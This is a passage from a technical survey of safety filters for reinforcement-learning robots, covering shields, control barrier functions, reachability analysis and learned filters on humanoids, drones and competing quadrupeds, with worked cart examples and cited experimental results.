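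A threshold δ sets how much risk the shield allows, but its meaning varies between papers. Jansen and colleagues use a relative rule, which allows an action if δ times its risk is no higher than the lowest risk available in that state. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) uses an absolute rule, which allows an action if its risk is at most δ. Raising δ makes a relative shield stricter and an absolute shield more lenient. The table shows what each rule allows if the risk is 1 percent for braking, 4 percent for coasting and 30 percent for accelerating.

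| δ | Relative rule | Absolute rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | All three actions | Braking |
| 0.05 | Braking, coasting | Braking, coasting |
| 0.5 | Braking | All three actions |

The rules also differ when every action is risky. Suppose braking has a risk of 30 percent and coasting 40 percent. Under the absolute rule with δ = 0.05, neither action passes, so Pranger and Könighofer's shield chooses the less risky one, braking. Under the relative rule with δ = 0.5, the cart may do either, because coasting is less than twice as risky as braking.

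Neither rule directly limits the risk of a whole run, because the calculation assumes that the machine behaves as safely as possible after the current action. Suppose an action has a 5 percent chance of causing a crash and otherwise leaves the machine where it was, and a perfectly safe alternative is always available. An absolute shield with δ = 0.05 would allow the risky action every time. A policy that took it 20 times would have a 64 percent chance of crashing.

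A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. A *pre-shield* gives the policy a list of allowed actions to choose from, while a *post-shield* lets it choose freely and replaces the chosen action if it is too risky. The replacement might be a fixed action such as braking, or the allowed action that the policy rates highest.

Building the model is most of the work. Engineers have to list the relevant states, estimate the probabilities and write code that matches each sensor reading to a state in the model. Pranger and Könighofer say that this can take considerable effort and expertise in special modelling languages, and that many reinforcement learning practitioners lack that expertise. Their software, TempestPy, connects shields to standard training programs and generates the models automatically for a family of grid-world test environments. For other tasks, users still have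 to supply a model.

The number of states also grows quickly with each detail added. Jansen and colleagues therefore left out everything that affects only the reward. In their smart factory example, the shield has to track where the robots are, but not which machines are waiting for an inspection. In their experiments, this made the models at least ten orders of magnitude smaller. They also learned how the other robots move by observing them, so the computed risks are only as accurate as those observations.

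### Control barrier functions

Many machines move continuously, and dividing their states into cells is awkward. A *control barrier function* instead describes the safe set with a formula, *h*, that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter limits how quickly *h* may fall. In its simplest form, the condition is

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ \ge\ -\alpha h,$$

where α is a positive number that the engineers choose. Far from the boundary, *h* may fall quickly. At the boundary, where *h* is zero, it may not fall at all, so the machine cannot leave the set.

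Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, describe the usual filter of this kind. At each step, it finds the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies the condition:

$$u^{*}=\arg\min_{u}\ \lVert u-u_{\text{proposed}}\rVert^{2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h.$$

The filter solves a small optimisation problem, which a computer can do many times a second. It leaves safe actions unchanged and corrects unsafe ones only as much as needed to satisfy the safety condition.

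For the cart, *h* can be the distance to spare, *h* = *d* − *v*²/4. At 1.3 m from the wall and 2 m/s, *h* is 0.3 and changes at a rate of −2 − *a*, where *a* is the acceleration. The condition becomes *a* ≤ 0.3α − 2. With α = 5, the limit is −0.5 m/s², so if the policy proposes coasting, the filter makes the cart brake gently. With only 0.1 m to spare at the same speed, the limit is −1.5 m/s², and with nothing to spare, the filter requires full braking. The barrier function therefore slows the cart earlier and more smoothly than the stopping-distance test does.

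With α = 10, the limit is 1 m/s², and the filter allows the acceleration that the stopping-distance test rejected. The condition assumes that the filter can correct the cart at every instant, but the cart keeps the same acceleration for 0.1 seconds. By the end of that step, it is 7.5 mm short of the distance it needs to stop. Hsu and colleagues warn that designers have to check what happens between time steps. In this example, a smaller α would be enough to prevent the shortfall.

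Finding a valid *h* is much harder. If *h* were just the distance to the wall, it would be shrinking at 2 m/s at that moment whether the cart was braking or accelerating, so the result of the condition would be the same for both. By the time the condition failed, the cart might be unable to stop. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) identifies finding a valid *h* as the main difficulty with barrier functions, because the formula has to account for how hard the machine can brake or steer, and for complicated machines such a formula may not be known. A machine near several obstacles also has to satisfy several conditions at once, and there may be no action that satisfies them all.

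### Reachability analysis

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* computes the safe set from a model of how the machine moves, so engineers don't have to guess a formula for it and only supply a safety margin *h*(*s*) that is positive wherever the machine has not failed. For the cart, this margin can be the distance to the wall. The method calculates the value *V*(*s*), the smallest margin the machine will ever have if it starts in state *s* and acts as safely as possible. If *V*(*s*) is positive, the machine can avoid failure forever.

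The value satisfies the *safety Bellman equation*, which Li (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, gives for a machine without disturbances as

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{h(s),\ \max_{a}V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\},$$

where *f*(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows when the machine takes action *a* in state *s*. The equation says that the worst margin from now on is either the present margin or the worst one after the best next action, whichever is smaller. Because the equation takes a minimum instead of adding up rewards, good moments cannot make up for a single failure.

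The cart's present margin is 1.3 m. The value of the next state is 0.3 if the cart brakes, 0.1 if it coasts and −0.0075 if it accelerates, as in the stopping-distance table. The highest of these is 0.3, so the equation gives *V* = min{1.3, 0.3} = 0.3. A negative value means the cart would leave the safe set, so if the policy proposes accelerating, the filter instead takes the action with the highest value, which is braking. The calculation therefore provides a fallback policy as well as a safe set.

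Engineers can also account for disturbances by assuming the worst one follows each action. If they allow for brakes as weak as 1.5 m/s², the cart's value is 1.3 − 1.33 = −0.03. The negative value correctly indicates that the cart is no longer guaranteed to stop in time.

A computer usually solves the equation by dividing the states into a grid, starting with *V* = *h* everywhere and applying the equation repeatedly until the values settle. The cart has two variables, so a grid with 100 points for each has 10,000 points. With six variables, it would have a trillion. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, report that engineers have used such grids on systems with at most six variables.

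### Filters that simulate the fallback forward

A filter can work without a map of the whole safe set if it checks that the machine will have a way out of its next state. Kim and colleagues compare three filters that do this by simulating the fallback policy from the current state. The simplest, *model predictive shielding*, simulates the proposed action for one time step and then the fallback. It allows the action if the simulated machine stays out of danger and ends in a set of states where the fallback can keep it safe indefinitely.

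For the cart, that final set consists of the states in which it stands still in front of the wall. If the cart coasts for one step and then brakes for a second, it stops 0.1 m from the wall, so the filter allows coasting. If it accelerates before braking, it is still moving when it reaches the wall, so the filter makes it brake instead.

This filter approves an action only if it has found a complete plan for stopping safely afterwards. If it finds no safe way to continue at the next step, it can carry out that plan, which remains safe as long as the model is accurate.

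The filter depends heavily on the quality of its fallback. If the cart's fallback brakes at only 1 m/s², the cart needs 2 m to stop from 2 m/s. The filter then treats every state closer than that as unsafe, even though the real brakes could stop the cart in half the distance.

The filter may also interfere when the original policy is doing nothing dangerous. In one of Kim and colleagues' simulations, a car drives along an empty lane. Its fallback is to move to another empty lane, but a moving obstacle occupies the lane in between. Model predictive shielding makes the car change lanes unnecessarily because it checks whether the lane change is possible, rather than whether the car would be safe driving straight on.

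A filter called *gatekeeper* reduces this problem by looking for a later moment to switch to the fallback. It simulates following the original policy for different lengths of time, up to a limit, and then switching to the fallback. It accepts the longest time for which the whole simulation stays safe. In the highway task, gatekeeper never interfered, while model predictive shielding left the original policy in control only 67.5 percent of the time.

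The third design, the *backup control barrier function*, uses the simulated fallback to build a barrier condition and then finds the closest action that satisfies it. This design left the highway policy in control 60.8 percent of the time.

The difference was more serious in a second task, where a robot had to travel along a corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly passed through at twice the robot's top speed. The robot's fallback was to hide in a pocket at the side. With gatekeeper, it hid once, came out when the simulation showed a safe way to continue, and reached the goal. With the other two filters, it kept retreating to the pocket and never reached the goal. These results are averages over five simulated runs. All three filters share the weakness in the cart example, where a simulation that models the brakes incorrectly gives the wrong answer.

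In the corridor task, searching over switching times originally took 10.9 milliseconds, about eight times as long as the single check, which took 1.3 milliseconds. Kim and colleagues removed the difference by simulating all the switching times in parallel. Gatekeeper loses most of its advantage if the search covers too short a time ahead or tries too few switching times.

### Learned filters for robots with many joints

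The Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, has 29 joints. Recording the angle and speed of all the joints takes 58 numbers, and a grid with 100 values for each number would need 10^116 points. A robot that navigates with a camera also has to judge its safety from images, and nobody has an exact formula for doing so.

*Safety-critical control for autonomous systems* (2024) explains how engineers can construct barrier functions for complex robots from barrier functions for much simpler models of them. For example, a filter for a walking robot might control only its speed and direction and leave the joints to a separate controller. The safety argument then also depends on how well the robot follows the commanded speed and direction.

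Another way is to train a neural network to estimate the safety value. The network needs no grid, and it can take images as input. Training uses a version of the safety Bellman equation. For each recorded step, Li moves the network's estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the safety value of taking action *a* in state *s*, towards the target

$$y=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\,\min\{h(s),\ Q(s',a')\},$$

where *s′* is the next state and *a′* is the action that the learned fallback chooses there. The discount factor γ is slightly below one and helps the estimates to settle.

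The discount also makes the values slightly too high. Suppose the current margin is 1 m and a collision with a value of −0.01 is certain at the next step. With γ = 0.98, the target is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × (−0.01), or about 0.01, which is positive even though the collision is unavoidable.

The guarantee is lost mainly because the network only approximates the solution. An exact solution satisfies the equation in every state, but training enforces it only in the states in the training data. *λ-Reachability* (2026) likewise notes that learned barrier functions need a separate check before anyone can claim they are safe. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) describes a choice between exact methods with formal guarantees and neural approximations that work on larger systems but lack those guarantees.

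Sue and colleagues acknowledge that their learned filter loses its guarantee when its value function is imperfect. They remedy this by raising the threshold an action has to pass. For example, if the network overestimates the cart's distance to spare by at most 0.05 m, requiring an estimate of at least 0.05 m makes the filter safe. But nobody knows the largest error in advance.

*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) restores part of the guarantee using *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that calculates a margin for error from a sample of test cases. In conditions like those in the sample, a robot that starts in the learned safe set is guaranteed to avoid failure with high probability, but only for a limited time. *CrossSafe* (2026) cites several filters that use conformal prediction in this way.

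Researchers are also trying to recover formal guarantees. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* uses a learned value function as the starting point for an exact reachability calculation. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the parameters of a small optimisation problem whose structure people can still analyse, and gives a condition sufficient to prove lasting safety. The method has been tested on benchmark tasks, and extending it to uncertain systems and real machines is future work.

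Filters without guarantees can still prevent many collisions. Yoo and colleagues trained a network in a photorealistic simulator to imitate a barrier-function filter. The original filter used the exact positions of the robot and the obstacles. The network had to reproduce that filter's corrections from three recent camera images, the robot's speed and the proposed action. The researchers then tested the network with three navigation policies in three places, on a wheeled robot that had to avoid walking people and fixed obstacles.

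The robot avoided collisions in 71 of 90 real-world runs with the filter and in 39 of 90 without it. It also ran out of time in nine runs with the filter and in two without, because the filter slows it down in crowded areas. In simulation, the network avoided collisions in 86 percent of runs, compared with 91.5 percent for its teacher. Much of the remaining danger therefore came from the teacher, which Yoo and colleagues had limited to what the camera could have seen. It had to estimate where people were going once they left the camera's view.

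### A humanoid filter fine-tuned on real data

Li's master's thesis shows how much worse a learned filter can perform on a real robot than in simulation, and how much of that loss a small amount of real data can recover. The filter controls the forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate of a Unitree G1, while the robot's own controller moves the joints. One network estimates the safety value of each proposed command from a camera, a laser scanner (LiDAR) or both. If the value falls below a threshold, a second network supplies a safer command. For training, Li defined failure as coming within 1 m of an obstacle.

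Li first trained the filters in a simulated copy of the laboratory, where the robot collided in 49 percent of runs without a filter, 30 percent with the camera filter, 20 percent with the LiDAR filter and 18 percent with the filter that used both sensors. An operator then drove the real robot by remote control while it recorded its sensor readings, its commands and the distance to the nearest obstacle. Li used the resulting 157 trajectories to fine-tune the filters without further trials on the robot.

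Because of the recordings, the robot did not have to try dangerous commands itself. However, the filter still has to estimate the safety of commands that the driver never gave.

Li tested each filter on the same ten layouts before and after fine-tuning. Each layout had a blue bin close to the robot's direct path to its goal. Without a filter, the robot hit the bin every time.

| Sensors | Reached goal safely, before | Reached goal safely, after | Collided, before | Collided, after |
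|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| LiDAR | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Both | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The camera filter was the least reliable on the real robot, which still collided in half of its runs with that filter after fine-tuning. The LiDAR filter transferred better to the real robot, probably because LiDAR measures distance directly. Li also tried adding a network that predicts the next sensor readings. After fine-tuning, this network reduced the camera filter's collisions by one and did not change the number of collisions or successes for the other two filters.

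Every filter reached the goal more often after fine-tuning, but ten layouts are too few to measure a collision rate precisely. A filter with a true collision rate of 30 percent would have a 15 percent chance of colliding at most once in ten runs. The filter with both sensors improved from two collisions to one, a difference of only one run.

The filters also let the robot enter the zone that Li had defined as failure. With both sensors and fine-tuning, the robot's closest approach averaged 0.68 m from the centre of the bin, inside the 1 m boundary. In one layout Li illustrates, the goal was 2 m ahead with the bin in between, so the robot could not have reached it without coming within 1 m of the bin. The boundary worked as a margin that made collisions less likely, whereas an exact reachability filter would have prevented the robot from crossing it.

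All the real tests took place in one laboratory with the same type of obstacle. Li plans to give the camera filter information about the shape and position of obstacles, so that it can recognise more than blue bins.

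## Training with the filter in place or adding it afterwards

Engineers can run a safety filter throughout training or add it to a finished policy. Adding it afterwards is simpler, because they can train the policy however they like. But once the filter is added, some of the policy's actions no longer have the effects they had in training.

### Overrides and oscillation

Suppose the cart approaching the wall has a policy that learned, without a filter, to accelerate at 1 m/s² at every step. At 1.3 m from the wall and 2 m/s, the filter replaces the acceleration with full braking. This leaves 0.3 m to spare, so at the next step the filter allows the acceleration, which uses up nearly all of the spare distance. At the following step the filter has to brake again, so the cart brakes hard, speeds up and brakes hard again within 0.3 seconds.

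Engineers call this kind of oscillation *chattering*. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, attribute it to controllers designed without considering the filter. Such a controller keeps issuing commands that would cross the safety limits, and the filter keeps blocking them. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) adds that frequent or large corrections can make a machine behave very differently from how its designers intended.

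A filter that picks the safe action closest to the policy's choice also doesn't account for the task. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAITH* that the smallest correction now may not lead to the most reward later. If a robot is heading straight for a pillar, the smallest safe correction may be to slow down in front of it. A policy that had learned to expect the correction could have steered around the pillar several steps earlier.

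### Flying a drone with and without filtered training

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured these effects on the Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadcopter. In simulation, the drone had five seconds to fly a figure of eight, and at each of 250 time steps it earned up to one point for being close to the path. The permitted region was 5 percent smaller than the path, so a drone that followed the path exactly would leave it. The filter planned 20 steps ahead and changed the policy's commands only as much as needed to keep the drone safe.

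The researchers made three changes to ordinary training:

- They ran the filter during training, so the drone carried out only corrected actions.
- They subtracted a penalty from the reward for each correction, equal to a weight α times the squared size of the correction.
- They started every episode in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan.

For comparison, *Safety Filtering While Training* also trained policies without the filter, some of them with a fixed penalty β for each violation. The paper trained each version five times and tested it from 100 starting points. The table gives the average results. Lower numbers in the fourth column mean smoother commands to the motors.

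| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter | Abruptness of commands, with filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| Ordinary, β = 0.1 | 210 | 222 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| Filtered, α = 1 | 214 | 31 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Filtered, α = 10 | 211 | 211 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| Filtered, α = 100 | 202 | 202 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

The ordinary policy lost about a tenth of its score when the researchers added the filter afterwards, and its commands were by far the most abrupt. Filtered training avoided most of this loss, but so did a well-chosen penalty for violations. The best filtered policy scored only 2 percent more than the best ordinary one, a small difference given that scores typically varied by about 14 points. The filter improved safety during training much more than it improved scores. The few remaining violations occurred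 because the researchers had softened the limits so that the filter could always find a solution.

The policy trained with α = 1 had come to depend on the filter, and its score fell sharply without it. The policy trained with α = 10 still scored well on average without the filter, but its scores varied widely. Every version broke the safety limits when it flew without the filter, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise against removing it.

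The three changes together made each training step five times slower in this simulation, but policies trained with filtering and safe starts passed a score of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps. This suggests that reaching that score in a simulator would take about twice the computing time. Needing fewer steps would matter more on a real drone, where each step takes flying time and risks a crash.

The researchers then trained policies in a more detailed simulator and flew each one five times on a real Crazyflie, with the filter on. Out of 375 points, the ordinary policy averaged 264 and the filtered policy with α = 1 averaged 316. An ordinary policy with a violation penalty of β = 1 reached 312, and its commands were smoother than those of the filtered policy. On the real drone, too, the penalty achieved most of the gain in score without filtered training.

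### The theorem

Oh and colleagues prove that a filter need not limit how well a policy can eventually perform, which is a common worry. They treat the filter as part of the environment, so that dangerous actions have safe effects for the agent. They show that the best policy in this filtered environment, when run through the same filter, achieves as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

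The theorem requires a *perfect* filter, φ. The filter's output φ(*s*, *a*) must keep the machine in the largest safe set for any action *a* the policy proposes in a state *s*. If the proposed action is already safe, the filter must not change it.

The proof compares two equations. In the filtered environment, the highest total reward available from a state satisfies

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\Big\{r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]\Big\},$$

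where *s′* is the state that follows the filtered action. For an agent that may choose only safe actions, the equation is

$$V(s)=\max_{a\ \text{safe}}\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]\Big\}.$$

A perfect filter blocks every unsafe action and passes every safe one unchanged, so both equations take the maximum over the same set of actions. Since the discount factor γ is below one, each equation has only one solution, so the two solutions are the same.

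For example, suppose the cart at 1.3 m can only brake, coast or accelerate, and that braking has a long-run value of 4 and coasting 5. The filter replaces acceleration with braking, so proposing acceleration also has a value of 4. Coasting is still the best choice, with a value of 5, just as it would be if acceleration were unavailable.

At the next step, braking is the only safe action. The filter turns all three proposals into braking, so they have the same value, and a policy that proposes acceleration there is just as good as one that proposes braking. The theorem covers the policy and filter together, so the policy may be dangerous without the filter.

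Oh and colleagues also show that learning is safe throughout, and that an algorithm guaranteed to converge in ordinary environments also converges in the filtered one if it still explores enough. If training stops when the policy's value is within some amount ε of the best possible value, the filtered policy's value is within ε of that of the best safe policy.

The proof assumes that the filter is perfect, that every episode starts inside the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment does not change over time. Brake wear would violate the last assumption. The theorem also allows chattering if the reward does not discourage it. In the Crazyflie experiments, policies trained with larger correction penalties flew more smoothly.

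### Testing the theorem

Zhang and colleagues ran a test in which a policy controls the acceleration of a point moving along a line. The point has to stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the reward pulls it towards targets 2 units away. The motion is simple enough to calculate both the exact safe set and the best safe policy, which has a return of −219.37. A policy trained through the exact filter averaged −219.40 and always kept the point within the limit when it started inside the safe set.

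They also trained policies through a cruder filter that ignored the limit on acceleration. With a cautious setting, the return fell to −241.39. With a permissive setting, the policy got a higher return than the best safe policy but broke the limit in every run.

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem on two harder tasks in Safety Gymnasium, a successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym. In one, a simulated car had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the other, it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall. The car's observations contained at least 40 numbers, too many to calculate the safe set exactly, so the researchers trained neural networks to estimate the safety value and provide a fallback policy.

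Oh and colleagues built two filters from these networks. The value filter relied on the estimated safety value, while the forward-simulating filter worked like model predictive shielding and simulated up to 100 steps of the fallback. They trained each version with five random seeds and compared them with two unfiltered methods. One was CPO, and the other was soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, which they trained with episodes that ended at the first violation.

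The car had no violations with the forward-simulating filter in either task. It had some with the value filter, because the network's estimates were sometimes wrong, but fewer than with the unfiltered methods. In the goal task, both filtered policies earned about as much as SAC, and CPO caught up only after much longer training. In the circle task, the policy with the forward-simulating filter learned fastest and earned the most. The theorem allows this because it compares the filtered policy with the best safe policy, which the other methods may not have found.

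The count of zero violations covers only the task policy's training. The filters' networks had already trained for 2 million steps, compared with 100,000 for the goal task, and they presumably needed to experience failures to learn where the danger was. The forward-simulating filter also needs accurate predictions of the car's movements, which are easier to get when the car is simulated.

### Slow learning and lost information

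The theorem describes the end result of learning, and Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning to future work. In their circle task, the filter probably helped because an agent trying to go fast would otherwise have spent much of its training hitting the wall. In the goal task, many direct routes were already safe, and the gain was smaller.

A filter can also hide information from the learner. At 1.3 m and 2 m/s, the cart may accelerate at up to about 0.93 m/s². If the filter picks the closest safe action, proposals of 1, 2 and 3 m/s² all become 0.93 and earn the same reward. The agent gets no indication that 3 was further from a safe action than 1. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) calls this *action aliasing*.

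Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of training with such a filter. Engineers can treat it as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues do, or build it into the policy and calculate how changing the proposed action would change the corrected one. Under mild assumptions, the best achievable value is the same either way. But in the second design, changing a proposal from 3 to 2.9 m/s² has a calculated effect of zero, so the learning algorithm has no direction in which to improve. In Markgraf and colleagues' experiments, aliasing harmed policies more when the filter was built in.

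The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, like the one in the Crazyflie experiments. The agent then loses more reward for proposing 3 than for proposing 1. With suitable penalties, built-in filters matched or outperformed filters in the environment on a range of tasks.

### Learned filters on a humanoid

The theorem doesn't show how to build a perfect filter, and nobody has one for a robot with dozens of joints. FAITH, the method of Zhang and colleagues, trains an approximate filter alongside the task policy. One network estimates the worst harm that would follow an action, and another corrects the actions the policy proposes. The task policy learns from the task reward with no penalty for danger, because the filter already changes the effects of its actions.

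FAITH also covers states in which every action leads to a violation. An ordinary filter has no safe action to choose there, but FAITH's chooses the action with the lowest predicted harm. When someone pushes the humanoid hard, it may give up its balance and fall away from a person nearby.

In simulation, a Unitree G1 had to follow walking commands while keeping every part of its body out of protected areas. Zhang and colleagues compared FAITH with an ordinary walking policy, and with that policy plus a barrier-function filter based on a simplified model of the robot. Each result comes from 4,096 runs.

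| Method | Runs without a violation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 |
| Filter added afterwards, cautious setting | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| Filter added afterwards, looser setting | 99.71% | 2,362 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 |

FAITH kept 97 percent of the unfiltered return, but the looser filter added afterwards did almost as well. The two differed in safety by about 10 runs in 4,096. For walking around obstacles, adding a well-tuned filter to an existing policy may be enough.

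Training through the filter mattered more in the Safety Gymnasium circle task. When Zhang and colleagues trained the task policy without the filter and applied it only afterwards, the average return was 8.96 instead of 19.20, and 98.44 percent of runs were safe instead of 100 percent. They also trained a new policy through a finished, frozen filter. This policy had a return of 18.46 and no violations, so engineers may be able to reuse a filter without retraining it.

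Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that FAITH has no formal guarantee. They demonstrated it on a real G1, using boxes in place of a person, but did not measure how often it failed there.

Engineers can also adapt the filter to a finished policy. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes a robot hand whose task policies stay fixed while a filter learns to correct them. The filter has a setting that engineers can adjust after training. At zero, the filter intervenes freely, and higher values keep it closer to the original policy.

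### Robots that compete

An opponent can exploit a badly matched policy and filter by steering the robot into situations where the filter keeps intervening. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a game between two four-legged Unitree Go2 robots on a 5.2 m by 3 m field. Each robot tries to reach the other's end first, and loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

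Their method, S2C, first trains a filter against a simulated opponent that tries to make the robot fail. It then trains the playing policies with the filter in place and keeps the filter during matches. Wu and colleagues extend the theorem of Oh and colleagues to such games. If both players have perfect filters and neither can gain by changing its policy in the filtered game, neither can gain by switching to another safe strategy in the real game. The result does not cover an opponent that uses unsafe strategies.

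Wu and colleagues compared S2C with four other training methods. They tested each of the four without a filter and with S2C's filter added after training, so the filtered versions differed from S2C mainly in how their policies were trained.

| Training method | Wins, no filter | Wins, filter added | Safe games, no filter | Safe games, filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0% | 51.3% | 84.2% | 87.6% |
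| Fixed penalty | 52.8% | 53.5% | 75.9% | 89.2% |
| CPO | 37.6% | 40.5% | 65.3% | 84.3% |
| Lagrange multiplier | 37.2% | 44.6% | 69.1% | 91.5% |

S2C won 76.5 percent of its games and played 90.0 percent of them safely. Adding the filter to the other policies brought two of them close to that level of safety, but none close to that win rate. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe actions in some states, so the filter interrupted them often. In a second game, where one robot attacked and the other defended, adding the filter lowered the win rates of three of the four methods. The win rate of the policy trained with episodes that ended at a violation fell from 68.1 to 46.0 percent.

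These results are the strongest case for training with the filter, because an opponent can exploit hesitation that would matter little on an empty field. A learned filter can still be far from perfect, since S2C broke a safety rule in one game out of ten. Against a human, a real robot using S2C succeeded in 7 of 10 trials as attacker, with two safety violations, and in 7 of 10 as defender, with one. The best alternative succeeded in five trials as attacker and six as defender.

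### Removing the filter after training

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) use a filter to teach a policy during training, then remove it. They argue that a humanoid's sensors give a noisy estimate of its position and movement, that its onboard computer has little time for extra calculations, and that a policy unaware of its filter may behave too cautiously. In simulation, the filter can use the robot's exact state instead of a noisy estimate.

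During training, CBF-RL corrects each action with a barrier function and reduces the reward for unsafe proposed actions. Suppose a robot is 0.5 m from an obstacle and the barrier condition limits its approach speed to twice that distance per second, or 1 m/s. If the policy proposes 1.5 m/s, the filter cuts the speed to 1 m/s. The policy receives penalties of 0.5 for exceeding the limit and about 0.63 for the size of the correction, before the designers scale the total.

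Yang, Werner and colleagues tested the two parts separately in a simple navigation task with 1,000 random layouts. The table shows how often the agent reached its goal without a collision.

| Training | Filter kept | Filter removed or never used |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

An agent trained with only the filter did worse without it than an agent with no safety training. The safety reward accounts for nearly all of CBF-RL's success after the filter is removed. The filter's contribution was clearer when the researchers randomly disturbed the agent's movements. Without a filter, the success rate was then 91.7 percent after training with both the filter and the reward, and 87.6 percent after training with the reward alone. Even so, removing the filter raised the failure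 rate from 1 percent to about 7 percent.

On a real Unitree G1, the combined policy steered around obstacles when its commands would have led to a collision. It also climbed stairs 0.3 m high, where a policy trained without CBF-RL caught its feet and stumbled. These demonstrations show that such a policy can transfer to hardware, but they don't measure how often it would fail in regular use.

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) found that whether an agent trained with a filter came to depend on it was partly a matter of chance. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, found a far more consistent failure in teams of robots. Three simulated robots trained using SAC with a filter collided in 98.3 percent of episodes when run without it.

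Gadipudi and colleagues give two reasons. Because of action aliasing, SAC values dangerous proposals by the results of the safe actions that replaced them. The filter also keeps the robots away from near-collisions, so the training data contain no examples of how to get out of one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends learning the value of the action the machine carried out instead of the one the policy proposed. This deals with the false values, but the training data still lack examples of escaping near-collisions.

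CBF-RL's safety reward did not prevent collisions in these teams either. In the version that Gadipudi and colleagues built on SAC, several robots controlling their own acceleration collided in 23 to 67 percent of episodes, depending on the number of obstacles and what the robots could observe. The reward penalises every approach to an obstacle or another robot, and every route through a crowded crossing requires such an approach.

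Their own method learns only from the corrected actions. It also generates artificial situations in which robots are close together or moving towards an obstacle, calculates what the filter would do, and trains the policy to do the same. No robot has to enter those situations during training. When each robot used only what it could sense nearby, the policies had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes without a filter. At the 95 percent confidence level, that result is compatible with a true rate as high as about one collision in 600 episodes.

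For robots that control their velocity directly, Gadipudi and colleagues prove that small copying errors do not build up. If a policy never exceeds the allowed approach speed by more than ν, the robot can enter its safety margin by at most ν/α, where α is the constant in the barrier condition. With ν = 0.1 m/s and α = 2 per second, that is 5 cm, so a wider margin would prevent a collision. However, ν is difficult to know for every situation the robots will meet. For robots that control their acceleration, the researchers relied on tests instead of a proof.

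A team of robots has a stronger reason than a single robot to do without the filter. The joint filter needs every robot's position and proposed action, and with 20 robots its calculation took 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time available for each control step. The learned policy took 0.6 milliseconds per robot regardless of team size. Policies trained with three robots caused no collisions in teams of up to eight, but with 20 robots in random layouts, collisions occurred in 3.3 percent of episodes. Real Crazyflie drones also flew without a filter in groups of three and five, and in 17 of 18 flights every drone reached its goal without contact. A motion-capture system supplied the drones' positions, and the researchers have not yet repeated the flights with onboard sensors.

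## Learning safe behaviour in the laboratory and reusing it on a new task

Engineers often know the hazards before they know the task. In a warehouse, for example, a robot must not hit shelves or people, but its delivery points change every week. The robot could first learn to avoid shelves and people in a controlled environment, with no deliveries to make, and later learn each delivery route on the real floor. For this to work, what it learned about danger must still hold on the real floor, and it must keep safety violations within the allowed limit while it learns each route.

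### A guide without a task

Yang and colleagues call their version of this idea SaGui, short for "safe guide". It uses two policies. The *guide* trains in the controlled environment, where it receives a cost for every unsafe event but no reward for any task. The *student* then learns the real task in the real environment with the guide's help. Engineers train the guide once and can use it for many students.

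An agent with a cost budget and no reward can stay safe by standing still, but a student can learn little from a guide that never moves. SaGui therefore rewards the guide for the distance it covers at each time step and for varying its actions, while a Lagrange multiplier keeps its cost within the budget. Yang and colleagues also trained a guide rewarded only for varied actions. It was safe too, but it explored a much smaller area, and its students needed more practice to find a good policy.

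The guide cannot do the real task itself, because its observations don't include a destination. The student's do. To pass on what the guide has learned, SaGui adds a bonus to the student's reward for actions that the guide would probably have taken:

$$r_{\text{student}}=r_{\text{task}}+\beta\,\log\pi_{\text{guide}}(a\mid s).$$

Here π<sub>guide</sub>(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the guide takes action *a* in state *s*. The weight β is the student's own Lagrange multiplier.

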